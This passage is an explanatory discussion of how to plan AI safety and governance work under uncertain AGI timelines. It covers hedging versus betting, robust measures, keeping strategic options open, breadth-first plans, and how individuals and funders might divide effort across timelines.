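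Ord distinguishes between hedging against the early arrival of advanced AI and betting on it. Hedging means putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability would suggest, because the world is least prepared for it. Betting means acting as though early arrival were certain. He thinks governments and universities hedge too little, while people who already work on AI safety may have started to bet and could be neglecting work that takes five years or more to pay off, such as founding a research field or an organisation.

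Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years from planning to having an effect. He sees about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. It only has to be 1.25 times as good as a project that has its effect immediately. For someone who puts the chance at 60%, the book keeps 40% of its value and has to be 2.5 times as good. Ord accepts that direct safety work may be worth more now than later because so few people are doing it. Even so, he guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years, it is still the best about half the time once AI timelines are taken into account.

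A portfolio makes sense mainly because of diminishing returns. The first few people to join a project usually achieve more than later ones, so once enough people are working on company safeguards, the next person may do more good by preparing a treaty. If the hundredth person achieved as much as the first, everyone should choose the project with the highest expected value.

Dividing effort between possible AGI dates in proportion to their probability can require spending all of the early years on the earlier date. Suppose that 500 people work on AI safety and that AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2033 or 2043. If it hasn't arrived by 2033, all 500 will spend the next decade preparing for 2043, or 5,000 person-years. To give the earlier date as much work, all of them would have to spend the entire decade before 2033 on it. This is a good argument for doing urgent work first, but it assumes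 that people can do the work for 2043 equally well if they start in 2033. They can't if that work includes growing a movement or building a treaty system that takes 15 years. Money also differs from labour because funders can save it for later.

### Measures that help on every timeline

Another response is to look for work that is useful whenever advanced AI arrives. Plausible examples are methods for supervising AI systems, tools for inspecting their internal workings and better governance of leading companies. Some people think work aimed at short timelines would usually still be useful if AI came later. Partly for this reason, one critic of Ord's essay, who gave a 50% chance of AI research being fully automated within five years, advised most people to focus on short timelines. Work designed for long timelines, such as recruiting high-school students, is much less useful if AI comes soon.

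Techniques designed for today's language models may be useless if a different kind of AI replaces them. Planning for a short timeline can also do harm if the timeline turns out to be long. As one person pointed out, AI companies justify pushing the frontier forward by saying that powerful AI is coming soon anyway and that they should be the ones to make it safe.

A project that helps on every timeline also isn't necessarily the best choice. Suppose one project lowers the risk by two points on both the short and the long timeline, a second lowers it by five points only on the short one, and a third lowers it by five points only on the long one. Whatever the probability of the short timeline, either the second or the third project lowers the risk by at least 2.5 points in expectation. The robust project is better only for someone willing to give up some expected benefit to avoid the chance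 of achieving nothing. If the specialised projects each lowered the risk by less than four points, the robust one could have the highest expected value at intermediate probabilities, as iterative alignment did in the worked example.

### Keeping options open

People can also choose a strategy that lets them switch to another once they know more. SammyDMartin and colleagues compared three global strategies and judged how hard each switch between them would be.

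| Change of strategy | How hard it would be |
|---|---|
| Cooperative Development to Global Moratorium | Fairly easy, since governments can tighten controls on frontier models in stages |
| Cooperative Development to Strategic Advantage | Possible, and could happen unintentionally if all the leading projects are in one country |
| Strategic Advantage to either of the others | Very hard, because arms races are difficult to stop and rivals have little reason to trust the country that started one |
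| Global Moratorium to Cooperative Development | Possible, and part of some moratorium plans, but an overhang could make progress very fast afterwards |
| Global Moratorium to Strategic Advantage | Apparently infeasible |

The last judgement seems too strong for a moratorium that collapses, since a race could follow.

The ability to switch away from a strategy later can outweigh its disadvantages. In an invented example, suppose there is a 70% chance that alignment is easy, in which case a race succeeds 90% of the time and cooperation 80%. If alignment is very hard, both fail, but governments that began with cooperation may be able to switch to a moratorium, which succeeds 70% of the time. A race then has a 63% chance of success. Cooperation has a 56% chance without switching, and would gain another 21 percentage points (0.3 × 0.7) if governments were certain to switch in time. Cooperation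 is therefore the better choice if the chance of switching in time is more than one in three.

Governments are much more likely to switch paths in time if takeoff is slow, so keeping options open is most useful to people who expect a slow takeoff. People who expect a fast one have to make more of their decisions in advance.

### Breadth-first plans

Michael Dickens, the donor who supports campaigns for a pause, thinks most safety plans depend on too many things going right. He calls them depth-first plans, because each step works only if the one before it has succeeded. His example is Google's April 2025 safety plan, which he considered the best from any leading AI company at the time. He lists eight conditions it depends on and says there are more. If each of the eight had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all eight were true would be only 43%.

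A breadth-first plan includes actions that depend on different conditions, so that one can succeed where another fails. If three actions each had an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one works would be 87.5%. Google's plan already has some breadth, since its developers try both to give a model acceptable goals and to limit the harm it could do if that fails. Dickens wants more breadth at every level of a plan, and regards MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* as the broadest plan published, because it looks for a good outcome in each of four possible futures.

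A plan that combines company safeguards, verification equipment and a draft treaty would be of some use whether advanced AI arrives in two years or fifteen. But a plan is less broad than it appears if its parts depend on the same condition. Company action, a short pause and a state-led race, for example, all need someone to solve alignment in the time they gain. A broad plan also takes more effort, and a small team that pursues three actions at once may do none of them well.

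### When one person has to bet

Siméon Campos's *AGI Timelines in Governance* (2022) gave the advice for before and after 2030 described earlier. A reader objected that planning around one timeline instead of a range of dates was indefensible given so much uncertainty. Moving the median by two years might change the probability of AGI by any given year by only a few percentage points. The reader was especially worried about gambles that look worthwhile only to someone overconfident about the date.

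Campos agreed that funders should consider the whole range of timelines and hedge, for example by supporting AI safety work in China even if they expect AGI soon. But he thought hedging would be impractical for individuals, and even for organisations. He thought they should choose a year by which they want to have solved their part of the problem, and plan for that. A person cannot spend a third of a career running for office and another third inside an AI company, and a team of five that prepares for every date may not finish anything in time if AGI arrives early.

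If individuals have to bet on a timeline, they can at least bet on different ones. Delaney recommends that people in AI companies and key government jobs focus on very short timelines and that high-school students focus on longer ones, even if they all agree about the probabilities. An engineer at OpenAI can improve the company's monitoring this month, while a 17-year-old will probably contribute most after several years of study.

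When people in AI safety choose their work separately, the field may not end up with a good portfolio. They read the same forecasts, so when those forecasts move earlier, many of them have the same reason to switch at once to work for short timelines. Funders are better placed to correct this because they can pay for the work that others are leaving, but they would need to know how much effort is going to each timeline. Ord finds the full portfolio hard to judge, and Delaney suggests that someone should measure it.
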